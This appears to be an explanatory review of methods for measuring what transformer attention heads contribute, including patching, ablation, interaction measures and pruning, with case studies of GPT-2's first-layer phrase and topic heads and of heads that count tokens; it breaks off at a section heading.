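The simplest method is to look at which tokens a head attends to. This shows where the head could have got its information, but not how much it wrote, because its output also depends on the value vectors. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a token whose value vector has length 0.1 and 10% to one whose value vector has length 5. The contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with little attention supplies most of the output. Ferrando and colleagues describe measures that correct for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to.

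Even a large output may have no effect on the answer. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two first-layer heads in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Their attention was about equally concentrated, but only one had a large effect when removed. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They found no significant correlation between a head's attention to the image and its contribution to the answer.

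Attention is sometimes a better guide to a head's contribution. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) found that the heads most relevant to a translation model's output usually concentrated their attention on one token. The clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which tended to attend to rare words but spread its attention more widely.

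### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution uses the fact that the logits are a sum. It takes the head's output at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding row of the right answer, minus the row of a wrong one:

$$\text{out}_h(n) \cdot (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})$$

This gives the head's contribution to the right answer's lead, provided the final LayerNorm's scale is held at its value from the same run. The head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so one can also divide the contribution among the attended tokens.

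The method works well for heads that act directly on the logits. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a model that places digits in a grid. One head lowers the logit of a digit throughout a column that already contains it, and slightly raises that digit's logit in neighbouring columns. This head therefore helps mostly by lowering the logits of wrong answers.

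Direct logit attribution does not measure a head's effects through later layers. The first-layer head that supplies an induction head with the previous token may add nothing directly to the logits, even though the prediction fails without it. A head can also make a large direct contribution that later layers cancel. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses direct attribution scores to rank heads but does not assume that the sum of the scores predicts the effect of changing those heads. Later layers and the final normalization can respond non-linearly to the change.

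### Ablation

An ablation replaces a head's output and recomputes everything after it. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over many texts, and resampled ablation with its output on another text.

The replacement determines what the test measures. Suppose a head adds 6 to a logit on half of all texts and 4 on the other half. On a text where it adds 6, zero ablation lowers the logit by 6, mean ablation lowers it by 1, and resampled ablation lowers it by 0 or 2, depending on the other text. Zero ablation also removes the 5 that the head adds on average, which later layers may rely on, and it can put the model in a state that no real text produces. Mean ablation keeps the average, but the head may never output the average vector on a real text. Resampled ablation uses a real output, but it brings in information from the wrong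 text.

Removing one head at a time can make every head look unimportant. Kim and colleagues mean-ablated each head's access to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's logit. Other heads may have carried the same information, or later heads may have changed their outputs to compensate (researchers call this compensation self-repair).

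### Activation and path patching

Activation patching compares two texts that differ in the information under study, such as one that contains "keep" and one that contains another word in its place. One records a head's output on one text, inserts it into the run on the other, and measures how the prediction changes. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) scores the change from inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run as

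$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

where each term is a difference between two logits. If the clean text gives a lead of +4, the corrupted text −2 and the patched run +1, the score is 0.5. In that paper's model, which classifies elliptic curves, the inputs that mattered most under patching were different from those that received the most attention.

Denoising inserts a head's clean output into a corrupted run to test whether that head can restore the answer when the other heads carry corrupted information. Noising inserts a head's corrupted output into a clean run to test whether the model still produces the answer without that head's information. The two methods can give opposite results for the same head.

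Patching can also misidentify what a head does. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts whose examples contradict one another. It explains that inserting a clean output into a head that detects the contradiction leaves the model with no contradiction to resolve, so the detecting head looks as if it had resolved it. The paper therefore uses direct logit attribution to find the heads that do the resolving.

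Patching every head separately in a large model takes too much compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports strong agreement between these estimates and full patching of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The paper still measures effects on behaviour by zero-ablating growing sets of heads, since good estimates for single heads don't establish what happens when many are missing.

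Path patching changes a head's output only for a chosen receiver. For example, a later head can receive an earlier head's corrupted output while the logits and all other components receive the clean output. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through later components.

### Cooperation and redundancy

To measure a joint effect, one has to run the model with both heads, with each alone, and with neither. Let $v(AB)$ be the model's score with heads A and B intact, $v(A)$ the score with only A intact, $v(B)$ the score with only B, and $v(\text{none})$ the score with both ablated. The interaction is

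$$I = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{none})$$

Suppose the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one model, the answer is right only if both heads work, and in another, either head is enough.

| | Model needs both heads | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| $v(AB)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $v(\text{none})$ | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of ablating one head | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from restoring one head alone | 0 | 1 |
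| Shapley value of each head | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

Ablating one head at a time shows that both heads matter in the cooperating model, but it reveals neither in the redundant one. Restoring one head after ablating both reveals the heads in the redundant model but not in the cooperating one. Noising and denoising can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

A head's Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, is the average change in score when that head is restored, taken over every possible order of restoring the heads one at a time. The values add up to $v(AB) - v(\text{none})$, so they divide the whole effect among the heads. But they can't distinguish cooperation from redundancy here, because each head's value is ½ in both models. With two heads, the Shapley value is the average of the drop in score from ablating only that head and the gain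 from restoring only that head. The interaction is the drop minus the gain, so the two measures complement each other.

The sign of an interaction is easy to get wrong. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) subtracts the sum of two separate effects from their joint effect and treats a negative result as redundancy. This is correct if each effect is a gain from a state in which both components are absent. If the effects are losses from ablation, redundancy gives a positive result. In the redundant model above, ablating either head alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers the result by 1, so the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 1.

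The paper measured a head together with a group of MLP neurons in several medical language models. Only AlphaMed-8B had a clear result (−1.806). The other results were at most 0.36 in absolute value, and the paper does not interpret them because they were not replicated. It also warns against dividing by the expected effect. The largest ratio in the study, +0.678, came from dividing two small numbers, 0.122 by 0.180.

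Some papers use "synergy" and "redundancy" to describe the information heads carry instead of their effects. Two heads can carry the same information even if the model uses only one of them. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores pairs of first-layer heads in GPT-2 and BERT by their mutual information, which is never negative, so its positive scores can't be evidence of cooperation in the sense used here. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also scores pairs of heads by information, but uses the scores to choose which heads to ablate.

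### The metric can create or remove an interaction

Suppose A and B are in the same layer and nothing non-linear follows. Ablating A then doesn't change what B writes. If A adds $a$ to a logit, B adds $b$ and everything else adds $c$, then

$$I = (a+b+c) - (a+c) - (b+c) + c = 0$$

The interaction is zero for every text, however large or small the contributions are. Replacing an output with its average instead of with zero changes $c$, but the interaction is still zero.

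The same two heads can interact strongly if the score is whether the model answers correctly. In the earlier example, each head adds 2 to the right answer's logit and a rival answer's logit is 3, so the model answers correctly only with both heads. If the rival's logit is 1, either head alone is enough.

| Interaction measured on | Rival at 3 | Rival at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer's lead over the rival | 0 | 0 |
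| Whether the right answer wins | +1 | −1 |
| Right answer's probability | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −0.74 | −0.74 |

The heads write the same thing in every case. When measured by accuracy, they seem to cooperate when the rival is strong and to duplicate each other when it is weak. When measured by log probability, which language models are usually trained to increase, they seem redundant in both cases, because a given rise in the logit adds less to the log probability when the probability is already high. If a dataset contained equal numbers of texts with strong and weak rivals, the average interaction on accuracy would be zero.

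An interaction on accuracy therefore doesn't show that the heads themselves compute an "and". The heads for "Colosseum" and "country" interact the same way. An interaction on the logits is more informative for two heads in the same layer, because it requires a later component or the final normalization to respond to their combined output. For heads in different layers, the interaction can also mean that the later head uses the earlier head's output.

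### Negative contributions

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and head B subtracts 2, while the only other candidate token has a logit of 0. Direct logit attribution assigns B a score of −2, and B's Shapley value for the logit is also −2. Ablating B raises the lead of "mind" over the other token from 1 to 3, so B looks harmful.

But imagine that "mind" is the next word in only 73% of such texts, and that the model with both heads gives it exactly that probability. Removing B raises the probability to 95% and the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word) from 0.58 to 0.86. If we tested only texts in which "mind" came next, removing B would look like an improvement, because the loss on those texts falls from 0.31 to 0.05.

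B can also prevent errors on other texts. Suppose the rival is the right answer and has a logit of 2. With A alone, "mind" would wrongly win by 3 to 2. Adding B lowers the logit of "mind" to 1, so the rival wins. The model would also be right with B alone or with neither head, so the interaction on accuracy is 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = +1. A positive interaction can therefore mean either that the model needs both heads to find the answer or that one head corrects the other's error.

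### Dividing credit among many heads

Early pruning experiments suggested that many heads were unnecessary. Voita and colleagues added a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model and penalized open gates. Removing 38 heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model.

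Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while closing the gates, so the remaining heads could take over the functions of those that were removed. The result shows that a translation encoder can work with few heads, but not that the other 38 contributed nothing in the original model. Michel and colleagues (2019) left the weights fixed and, according to *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022), could still remove half of all heads while keeping reasonable performance. This is better evidence of redundancy in the model as trained.

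Michel and colleagues ranked heads by the size of a gradient, which is large for both helpful and harmful heads. To separate the two, Held and Yang estimated Shapley values for the 144 heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model they had trained on English examples of two tasks. An exact calculation would need $2^{144}$ evaluations, so they instead removed heads in random orders and stopped each sequence once fewer than half remained. Their estimates therefore mostly describe what a head adds when much of the network is intact.

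They then removed the heads whose values were reliably negative. In a test of logical inference between sentences, this was four to nine heads for each language. The table gives accuracy averaged over 15 languages, where each method removed the same number of heads.

| Heads removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Chosen at random | 70.1% |
| Lowest gradient scores | 74.1% |
| Negative Shapley values | 75.2% |

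In a test of Chinese part-of-speech labelling, removing 18 heads with negative values raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing the 18 heads with the lowest gradient scores instead lowered it to 48.9%, and removing 18 at random raised it to 55.3%. The gains show that the sign of a head's contribution is informative. But a negative value applies only to the texts used to measure it. For example, one head in the sixth layer had a strongly negative value for 14 of the 15 languages and a positive value for Swahili.

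Kim and colleagues used regression instead. For each picture, they ablated a random 75% of heads, repeated this 10,000 times, and fitted a model in which each intact head adds a fixed amount to the answer's logit. On held-out combinations, this model explained more than 77% of the variance on average in all ten vision-language models. Selecting heads by their fitted contributions also recovered most of the logit with fewer heads than selecting them by attention or single ablations.

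An additive model can still fit well when heads interact. If either of two heads is enough and each stays intact a quarter of the time, a regression gives each a coefficient of ¾ and explains 86% of the variance. If the model needs both, each coefficient is only ¼. Ablating most heads therefore gives larger coefficients to heads that can produce the result alone. Kim and colleagues found signs of redundancy in another test. They had to remove many more heads to bring the logit below 20% of its normal value than they had to restore to bring it back to 80%, and the difference grew with model size.

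In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted a gate between 0 and 1 for every head in four Llama 3 models, keeping the model weights fixed. They did this once with a slight pressure on the gates to open and once with a slight pressure to close. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open both times, interfering if it stays closed both times, and irrelevant if it follows the pressure. Ablating heads in order of the scores from these gates had the predicted effects on performance.

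The fits differed greatly between random starting points. On syntax tasks, 68–73% of heads were facilitating in at least one of ten fits, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. On mathematics, 74–81% were facilitating in at least one fit and 18–38% in all ten. Redundancy would explain this instability. When two heads are interchangeable, a fit that favours closed gates needs to keep only one, and different fits can keep different ones. If the model needs both heads, every successful fit has to keep both.

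Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with patching on two groups of tasks. Heads that patching identified scored significantly higher than the others. But the researchers used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits, so the comparison shows that these heads belong to some sufficient set, not that the methods agree on one set.

### Interactions among ten heads in GPT-2 small

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measured interactions between heads directly in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They chose ten heads that help GPT-2 small complete sentences such as the one about John and Mary, and tested all 1,024 combinations of intact and mean-ablated heads. They scored each combination by the right name's lead over the wrong one, averaged over 30 prompts, and repeated the test with five samples of prompts.

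For each pair, they computed the interaction in all 256 states of the other eight heads and recorded the largest positive and largest negative values. An induction head cooperated with four heads that help suppress the repeated name. Its largest positive interaction with them averaged 0.383, and its largest negative one averaged 0.003 in size. The induction head was redundant with a head that detects duplicate tokens. For that pair, the largest positive interaction was 0 and the largest negative one was 0.226 in size.

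The results were less clear for heads with the same role. Aghilar and colleagues' figures suggest stronger cooperation than redundancy between these heads, although they describe them as mainly redundant. Among the three heads that copy the right name to the output, the average extremes were 0.272 for positive interactions and 0.165 for negative ones. These heads can cooperate in some states and replace each other in others. Because the figures are maxima, they don't show how a pair usually behaves.

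Aghilar and colleagues report that patching barely detected three heads that took part in strong interactions. They score a single head by restoring it while the other nine stay ablated, so the score is likely to miss any head whose effect depends on other heads. Ablating such a head in the intact model might have revealed its effect. The scores also changed with the set of heads under study. Restoring one of the suppressing heads alone gave a gain of 0.467 in the ten-head study and 0.017 in an extension to 26 heads.

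Even a table of the interactions between every pair of heads can miss a joint effect if it covers only one state of the remaining heads. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for a task whose answer is 1 if an odd number of three bits are 1. When any one bit is hidden, the other two give no information about the answer, so every pair has an interaction of zero. When the third bit is visible, the interaction between the other two is ½ on the paper's measure.

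### Testing a claim that two heads cooperate

The following procedure combines these methods:

1. Decide what the claim means before measuring anything. "Both heads raise the right answer" is a claim about their contributions to the logits, while "the model needs both heads" is a claim about what happens without them.
2. For a task with two tokens, prepare texts with both tokens, with each alone and with neither. Check with attention patterns and direct logit attribution that each head responds to its token and writes what the claim predicts.
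3. Run the model with both heads, each alone and neither, using mean ablation and then resampled ablation. Compute the interaction for each text, both on the right answer's lead and on whether it wins, before taking any average.
4. Repeat the measurement with the outputs of all other components and the final scale held fixed, and change only what each head sends directly to the logits. The interaction on the lead must now be zero. Any interaction in the full run therefore came from later components, the final normalization or one head's effect on the other.
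5. Compare the pair with other pairs whose separate effects are about as large, then test it on new texts and with some of the other heads ablated. If the interaction changes sign, the claim holds only under the conditions in which it stayed positive.

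## How do the first-layer heads of GPT-2 detect phrases and topics?

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Heads in the first layer read only token and position embeddings, so one can work out much of their behaviour from the weights. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) argues that six of these heads together compute roughly one weighted sum over the surrounding text, which MLP neurons use to detect topics and styles. Three other heads attend to the last few tokens and help recognise words and names that span several tokens.

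### Four groups of heads

Researchers number the heads from 0 to 11. The positional kernels and the tokens that each head favours suggest four groups.

| Heads | Positional kernel | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Mostly the last five tokens | Joining the pieces of words and names |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Decays over about 50 tokens | Averaging the surrounding text |
| 1, 5 | Decays slowly (head 1), nearly uniform (head 5) | Finding copies of the current token |
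| 11 | Nearly uniform | Unclear |

Some heads fit more than one group. Head 10 also favours copies of the current token, but it attends fairly evenly to everything else. The post *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT 2* lists three heads in this layer that find duplicates. It also describes a neuron that activates only when an earlier copy of the current token is far enough back. Subtracting head 1's output from head 5's could produce this response, because head 1 favours nearby copies and head 5 attends almost equally to near and distant ones.

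Another researcher examined the layer's weights by hand and also grouped heads 3, 4 and 7 together, and heads 1, 5 and 10 together. But they counted head 6 among the phrase heads because it favours pieces of foreign names and computer code. Head 6 has a broad kernel, so its group depends on whether one classifies heads by position or by content.

### Joining the pieces of a word

GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". The second piece alone is ambiguous, since it also ends "aliens". The model can recognise the whole word in three steps:

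1. At "iens", a local head gives a high score to "sap", both because it is close and because the two pieces often occur together.
2. The head's OV circuit writes information about "sap" into the residual stream at "iens", which already contains the embedding of "iens".
3. A neuron in the following MLP receives some input from each piece and activates only when the total passes its threshold.

The third step supplies the "and" that a sum of head outputs can't compute.

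The first step needs both closeness and a matching token. Suppose a local head's kernel gives 30% to the previous position and 1% to the position ten tokens back, and that "sap" has a content factor of 50 while every other token has a factor of 1. Then "sap" gets 96% of the attention from "iens" when it is the previous token, but only 34% when it is ten tokens back, although the two pieces match just as well.

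*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studied this first step. In detokenization, early layers turn pieces of words into representations of whole words and names. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that respond to such combinations, including one for "Libertarian", which the tokenizer splits into two pieces. Kamoda and colleagues asked whether the attention weights alone would show how the model combines the pieces.

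They split every first-layer attention score into six terms. The current token contributes its embedding, its position embedding and a fixed query bias, and each of these three interacts with the earlier token's embedding and with its position embedding. The term that compares the two tokens is

$$\frac{e_n^T\, W_{QK}\, e_i}{\sigma_n\, \sigma_i}$$

where $e_n$ and $e_i$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, and $\sigma_n$ and $\sigma_i$ are the standard deviations by which LayerNorm divides the stream at their positions. Kamoda and colleagues folded LayerNorm's other operations into the weight matrices without changing any attention pattern.

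The six terms add up to the exact score, but $\sigma_i$ still depends on both the token and its position. To separate the two, Gibson approximates each key as a content part plus a position part, so that the attention pattern factorises. For the six averaging heads, this approximation typically moves about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

Keeping the division by $\sigma_i$ explicit also showed how the first position can attract attention. Its position embedding has an unusually large variance, which makes $\sigma_i$ large. Without LayerNorm, the first position's score would be strongly negative, but dividing by a large $\sigma_i$ brings it closer to zero, and therefore above many other scores. In longer texts, the scores of nearby tokens can exceed it.

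Two of the six terms explain why the heads favour nearby tokens. The interaction between the query bias and the earlier position rises almost linearly with position, much like ALiBi's penalty on distance. The interaction between the two positions is wavy but tends to favour recent tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, the waves almost disappeared. At position 500 in ordinary web text, head 7's average attention closely matched this prediction from the weights. Head 1's did not, because its attention depended more on whether a token was a copy of the current one than on the token's position.

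### Which heads match the pieces?

To find the heads that match word pieces, Kamoda and colleagues ranked all 50,257 tokens by the token-comparison term, once for each possible current token. They then used AUROC to measure how well each ranking picked out the tokens that often come directly before the current one in web text. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Head 7 had the highest average, 0.88, which supports its role in joining pieces. But heads 11, 6 and 0 came next, with 0.81, 0.79 and 0.73, ahead of the local heads 4 (0.69) and 3 (0.63).

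A head can therefore score high without being a phrase head. The ranking ignores position, and a head with a broad kernel spreads its attention over many tokens even if it favours the right partners. Words on the same topic also tend to occur next to each other, so a head that responds to topics can score high too.

Common words may also inflate the scores. A word like "in" often precedes many different tokens, so a head can produce a good ranking by favouring common words whatever the current token is. In the analysis by hand, head 7's token-comparison term favours "in" for every current token, and the query bias more than reverses this preference. Kamoda and colleagues likewise found that head 7's bias term favours rare tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency. The AUROC uses only the comparison term, so it may not reflect how well the head's full score picks out phrases.

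### Do the local heads divide the phrases among themselves?

Kamoda and colleagues list examples of words and names for which a head's comparison term ranks the right partner near the top. The numbers in brackets are ranks among all 50,257 tokens.

| Current token | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yo" | "Tok" (1) | "Tok" (6) | "Tok" (1) |
| "Korea" | – | "North" (1) | "North" (1), "South" (3) |
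| "Obama" | – | "Barack" (3) | "President" (2), "Michelle" (3) |
| "century" | "19" (1), "nineteenth" (7) | – | "21" (1), "twentieth" (6) |

The heads overlap on "Tokyo" and "North Korea". The rows for "Obama" and "century" hint that the heads divide phrases among themselves, but the list is only a selection, so a dash doesn't mean the head misses the phrase. The list also includes examples from heads outside the local group, such as "potassium chloride" for head 10 and "Barack Obama" for heads 1 and 5. The study did not test whether the local heads divide phrases, and these examples don't establish it.

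The researcher who went through the weights by hand found that most partners that one local head scored highly also scored highly in another, but each head seemed to have areas of vocabulary where it was strongest. That would make the heads partly redundant and partly specialised. Two heads that attend to the same piece could still write different information about it, but neither analysis examined this.

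The local heads also don't seem to follow the convolution construction, in which each head attends to one fixed distance. All three kernels cover several recent positions, so moving "sap" from one token back to two mainly changes how much attention it gets.

The account of detokenization is also incomplete. A word that is already a single token doesn't need joining to the word before it, but the preference for nearby tokens still applies to it. Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model avoids joining such words.

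### Six heads as one weighted sum

A topic rarely depends on a particular pair of neighbouring tokens, so a broad average is more useful for detecting it. Gibson argues that although the six heads have different QK and OV circuits, they mostly combine their evidence in a simple way, because their kernels are similar and their softmax denominators vary little.

Let $v_{h,j}(t)$ be the amount that head $h$ would add to the input of neuron $j$ if it gave all its attention to token $t$. With the kernel values $p_{h,i}$, content factors $f_h$ and softmax denominators $D_h$ from the earlier factorisation, the six heads together add

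$$\sum_{h}\sum_{i \le n} \frac{p_{h,i}\, f_h(x_i)}{D_h}\, v_{h,j}(x_i)$$

Gibson then makes two substitutions. One typical kernel $p_i$ replaces the six separate kernels, and a constant $\bar D_h$ replaces each denominator. Changing the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_{i \le n} p_i\, c_j(x_i), \qquad c_j(t) = \sum_h \frac{f_h(t)\, v_{h,j}(t)}{\bar D_h}$$

The neuron now receives a weighted sum with one fixed contribution, $c_j(t)$, for each kind of token. Within that contribution, the heads can reinforce or cancel each other. If one head adds 3 for "colour" and another subtracts 1, the neuron receives 2 times the kernel value.

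Holding the denominators constant makes the contributions independent of one another, so adding a word to the text doesn't change the contributions of the other words. In the pair task, by contrast, adding one signal token could take attention away from another, and the two heads used this competition to identify the pair. The formula also treats the scale of the LayerNorm before the MLP as fixed for a given position and current token.

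It is plausible to treat the denominator as constant because these kernels are broad. A kernel that shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens effectively averages over 100 tokens. If the content factors vary as much as in the earlier ALiBi example, the denominator varies by about 5%. With a kernel spread evenly over five tokens, it would vary by 22%, so treating it as constant would work badly for the local heads.

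This explains why a denominator stays steady within one text. Different texts, such as a program and a novel, contain different tokens, so their denominators will be similar only if the head's average content factor is also similar across kinds of text. Gibson measured the denominators in 1,000 web texts and found this to be roughly true.

Gibson takes the constants from a single calibration text with an average share of stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), because they can't be calculated from the weights alone. One can then calculate $c_j(t)$ for the whole vocabulary without running the model again.

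### The neuron for Commonwealth spelling

Gibson then looked for neurons that respond strongly to this sum. For each of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP, he took the 20th largest contribution in absolute value and kept the neuron if this exceeded a threshold. Using the 20th largest instead of the largest excludes neurons that respond to only a handful of tokens. At least 100 neurons passed the threshold, and for most of them the contributions pointed to a recognisable topic, language or style. Many of these topics did not occur in the calibration text.

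Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "favour", "colour", "centre", "Labour", "London" and "£", and its largest negative ones from "favor", "color", "center", "mom" and "Texas". Fragments such as "recogn" and "organis" also contribute positively. "Recogn" probably appears because the tokenizer splits "recognise" but has a single token for "recognize", which counts towards American English.

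The following example uses invented contributions of +10 and −10, and a kernel that loses a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens.

| Earlier word | Tokens back | Kernel value | Contribution | Effect on the neuron's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "colour" | 10 | 1.6% | +10 | +0.16 |
| "programme" | 30 | 1.1% | +10 | +0.11 |
| "Texas" | 60 | 0.6% | −10 | −0.06 |
| Total | | | | +0.21 |

One mention of Texas doesn't outweigh two British spellings. If those were spelled "color" and "program" instead, the total would be −0.33. This calculation resembles naive Bayes, a simple classification method that adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. No particular word is necessary, and word order hardly matters, except that recent words count more.

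The table of contributions also shows that a text with many ordinary British spellings can activate the neuron. The texts that activate it most are misleading because they are mainly price lists full of "£" signs, and repeating the strongest evidence gives the highest activation. An automatic labelling method had described the neuron as responding to countries, regions and amounts of money.

Like neuron 704, neuron 300 responds to British English, but their outputs point in opposite directions, so the two neurons may partly cancel each other.

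### How accurate is the combined sum?

The denominators vary most in heads 0, 6 and 8, which Gibson attributes to the changing share of stop words. Programming texts are outliers for heads 6 and 8. In ordinary prose, treating the denominators as constant can cause errors of up to about 25% for these two heads and clearly smaller errors for the others.

If a denominator is 25% above its calibrated value, all of that head's contributions shrink by 20%, but the head still favours the same words. When all six denominators rise together, the topic signal gets weaker but keeps its sign. Denominators that move in different directions cause a larger problem. In the Bible, which has many line breaks, head 6's denominator is below average and head 8's is above average, so head 6 has more influence on the sum than the calibration implies, and head 8 has less.

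The start of a text is another exception. A marker that opens each text takes up much of these heads' attention for roughly the first 50 tokens, leaving less for the words that indicate the topic.

An earlier version of the analysis, published on a forum, compared predictions with the actual input to a neuron that responds to religious texts. The predictions followed the input's overall rise and fall and tended to correctly predict when the neuron activates, but they had noise of about ±0.5 at individual tokens. That may be accurate enough to identify what a neuron detects, but not to replace the neuron in an exact account of the later layers.

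This noise probably comes mainly from the choice of current token, which affects the content factors. Gibson always uses "the" because it occurs in every kind of text, and places it halfway through the model's maximum text length. The resulting table of contributions may be wrong when the current token is a different word.

Analysing the heads at "the" could also hide how they specialise. According to the analysis by hand, heads 0, 2 and 8 favour words that help to settle the meaning of the current token. For example, "Aber" can begin the names of both the clothing brand Abercrombie and the Harry Potter character Aberforth, and at this token head 2 favours words that distinguish the two contexts. Head 0 seemed most selective for sport and programming, head 2 for fiction and geography, and head 8 for cars and drugs. "The" needs no such clarification, so the heads would look most alike there.

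No independent group seems to have replicated the combined sum. Gibson's preprint develops the same author's forum posts, and the other two analyses examine the same weights without testing the sum. All of this work concerns one layer of a small model. Kamoda and colleagues note that their six terms depend on GPT-2's learned position embeddings and query biases. Later models such as Llama 3 use rotary embeddings and have no query biases, so their heads must get any preference for nearby tokens in another way.

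## When heads count tokens, do they split the work or repeat it?

To find out whether a text contains more 1s than 0s, one head could measure the 1s and another the 0s, and the sum of their outputs could compare the two. Or every head could make the whole comparison, and adding their outputs would only make the answer more reliable. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) looked in small trained models for heads that all do the same job, which they call a pseudo-ensemble.

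### A comparison that one head can make

Each string in the artificial language Count01 contains 0s, 1s and 2s in random order, followed by an equals sign. The next token must be 4 if there are more 1s than 0s, and 5 otherwise. The 2s are irrelevant. For example, 4 should follow "1 2 0 1 2 =", and 5 should follow "0 2 1 0 =". After the 4 or 5, the model must output a marker that ends the string.

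Training strings have up to 100 of each digit. Test strings are longer, with between 151 and 200 each of 0s and 1s, and up to 200 2s. Their 0s and 1s are also more evenly balanced, with 1s always making up between 43% and 57% of the two combined.

The main model has one attention layer with 16 heads and a 32-dimensional residual stream, so each head has two dimensions. It has no MLP. Because it also has no position embedding, the order of the digits can't affect the answer.

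Deciding whether a sequence has more 1s than 0s only requires their proportion, which a head's weighted average can supply. Suppose a head gives every 0 and every 1 the same weight and ignores everything else. Its output then lies on the line between the value vectors of 0 and 1, and it is closer to that of 1 exactly when there are more 1s.

Even one dimension is enough. Zsámboki and colleagues give weights for a model whose stream and only head are both one-dimensional. The value of 0 is a large number $N$, and the value of 1 is $N+1$. At the equals sign, the head scores each 1 one point higher than each 0, so a 1 gets $e$ (about 2.7) times as much attention. The 2s score so much lower that they hardly count. With $n_0$ 0s and $n_1$ 1s, the output is approximately

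$$N + \frac{e\,n_1}{n_0 + e\,n_1}$$

This is $N + 0.73$ when the numbers are equal, $N + 0.82$ for three 0s and five 1s, and $N + 0.62$ for five 0s and three 1s. The output layer can therefore choose 4 whenever the result is above $N + 0.73$. One step later, the head attends to that 4 or 5, whose value is $N^2$, and the output layer ends the string when it receives such a large number.

### Three measures of a head's contribution

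One head could do the task, so Zsámboki and colleagues measured what each of the 16 trained heads does. They used three measures, for single heads and for groups.

- Learned accuracy is the model's accuracy when zero ablation removes all the other heads and the trained output layer stays as it is.
- ROC AUC uses the logit of 4 or of 5 as a score. It is the probability that a random string from one class scores higher than a random string from the other. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The paper takes the better result of the two logits.
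- Separation accuracy ignores the trained output layer. It fits a new linear boundary to the heads' outputs on the training strings and measures how well that boundary classifies the test strings.

An invented example shows how far these measures can differ. Suppose the logit of 5 is always 0, and two heads contribute to the logit of 4.

| Contribution to the logit of 4 | More 1s | Not more 1s | Learned accuracy |
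|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +5 | +3 | About 50% (always 4) |
| Head B | −3 | −5 | About 50% (always 5) |
| Both heads | +2 | −2 | 100% |

Each head has an ROC AUC of 1 and a separation accuracy of 100%, because its output always differs between the classes. But each head also adds a constant, +4 or −4, that is larger than this difference. When the heads' outputs are summed, the constants cancel and the differences add up.

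The trained heads resemble this example. In the model the paper describes in most detail, seven of the 16 heads had a separation accuracy of about 98% or more. Six were within about three percentage points of guessing, and the other three reached 59%, 64% and 96%. Training from two other random starts produced eight and five heads at or above 98%. Zsámboki and colleagues report that, across their experiments, about half of the heads succeeded and about 40% failed.

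On learned accuracy, by contrast, all but one of the heads scored 50% alone, and only two pairs scored above 80%. But the results for pairs vary between models. In one of the other random starts, two pairs scored 100%, though that test used only 16 strings. A pair that is right 83% of the time would get all 16 right in about one test out of 20.

Groups of three or four heads separated the classes almost perfectly, and their ROC AUC was nearly as high. The heads may not need to combine their evidence to do this, because seven of the 16 heads were successful, and a random group of three includes at least one of them 85% of the time, while a group of four does so 93% of the time. Learned accuracy became high only with most of the heads, and perfect only with all 16.

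The 50% scores also depend on the kind of ablation. If we replaced head B in the table with its average output of −4 instead of zero, the logit of 4 would be +1 or −1, depending on head A, and the answer would always be right. Zsámboki and colleagues report only zero ablation, which removes the other heads' constants that balance the remaining head's own. The low scores therefore don't show that the trained output layer ignores the successful heads. The ROC AUC results suggest that most heads push the logits in a useful direction.

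### Where the opposite biases come from

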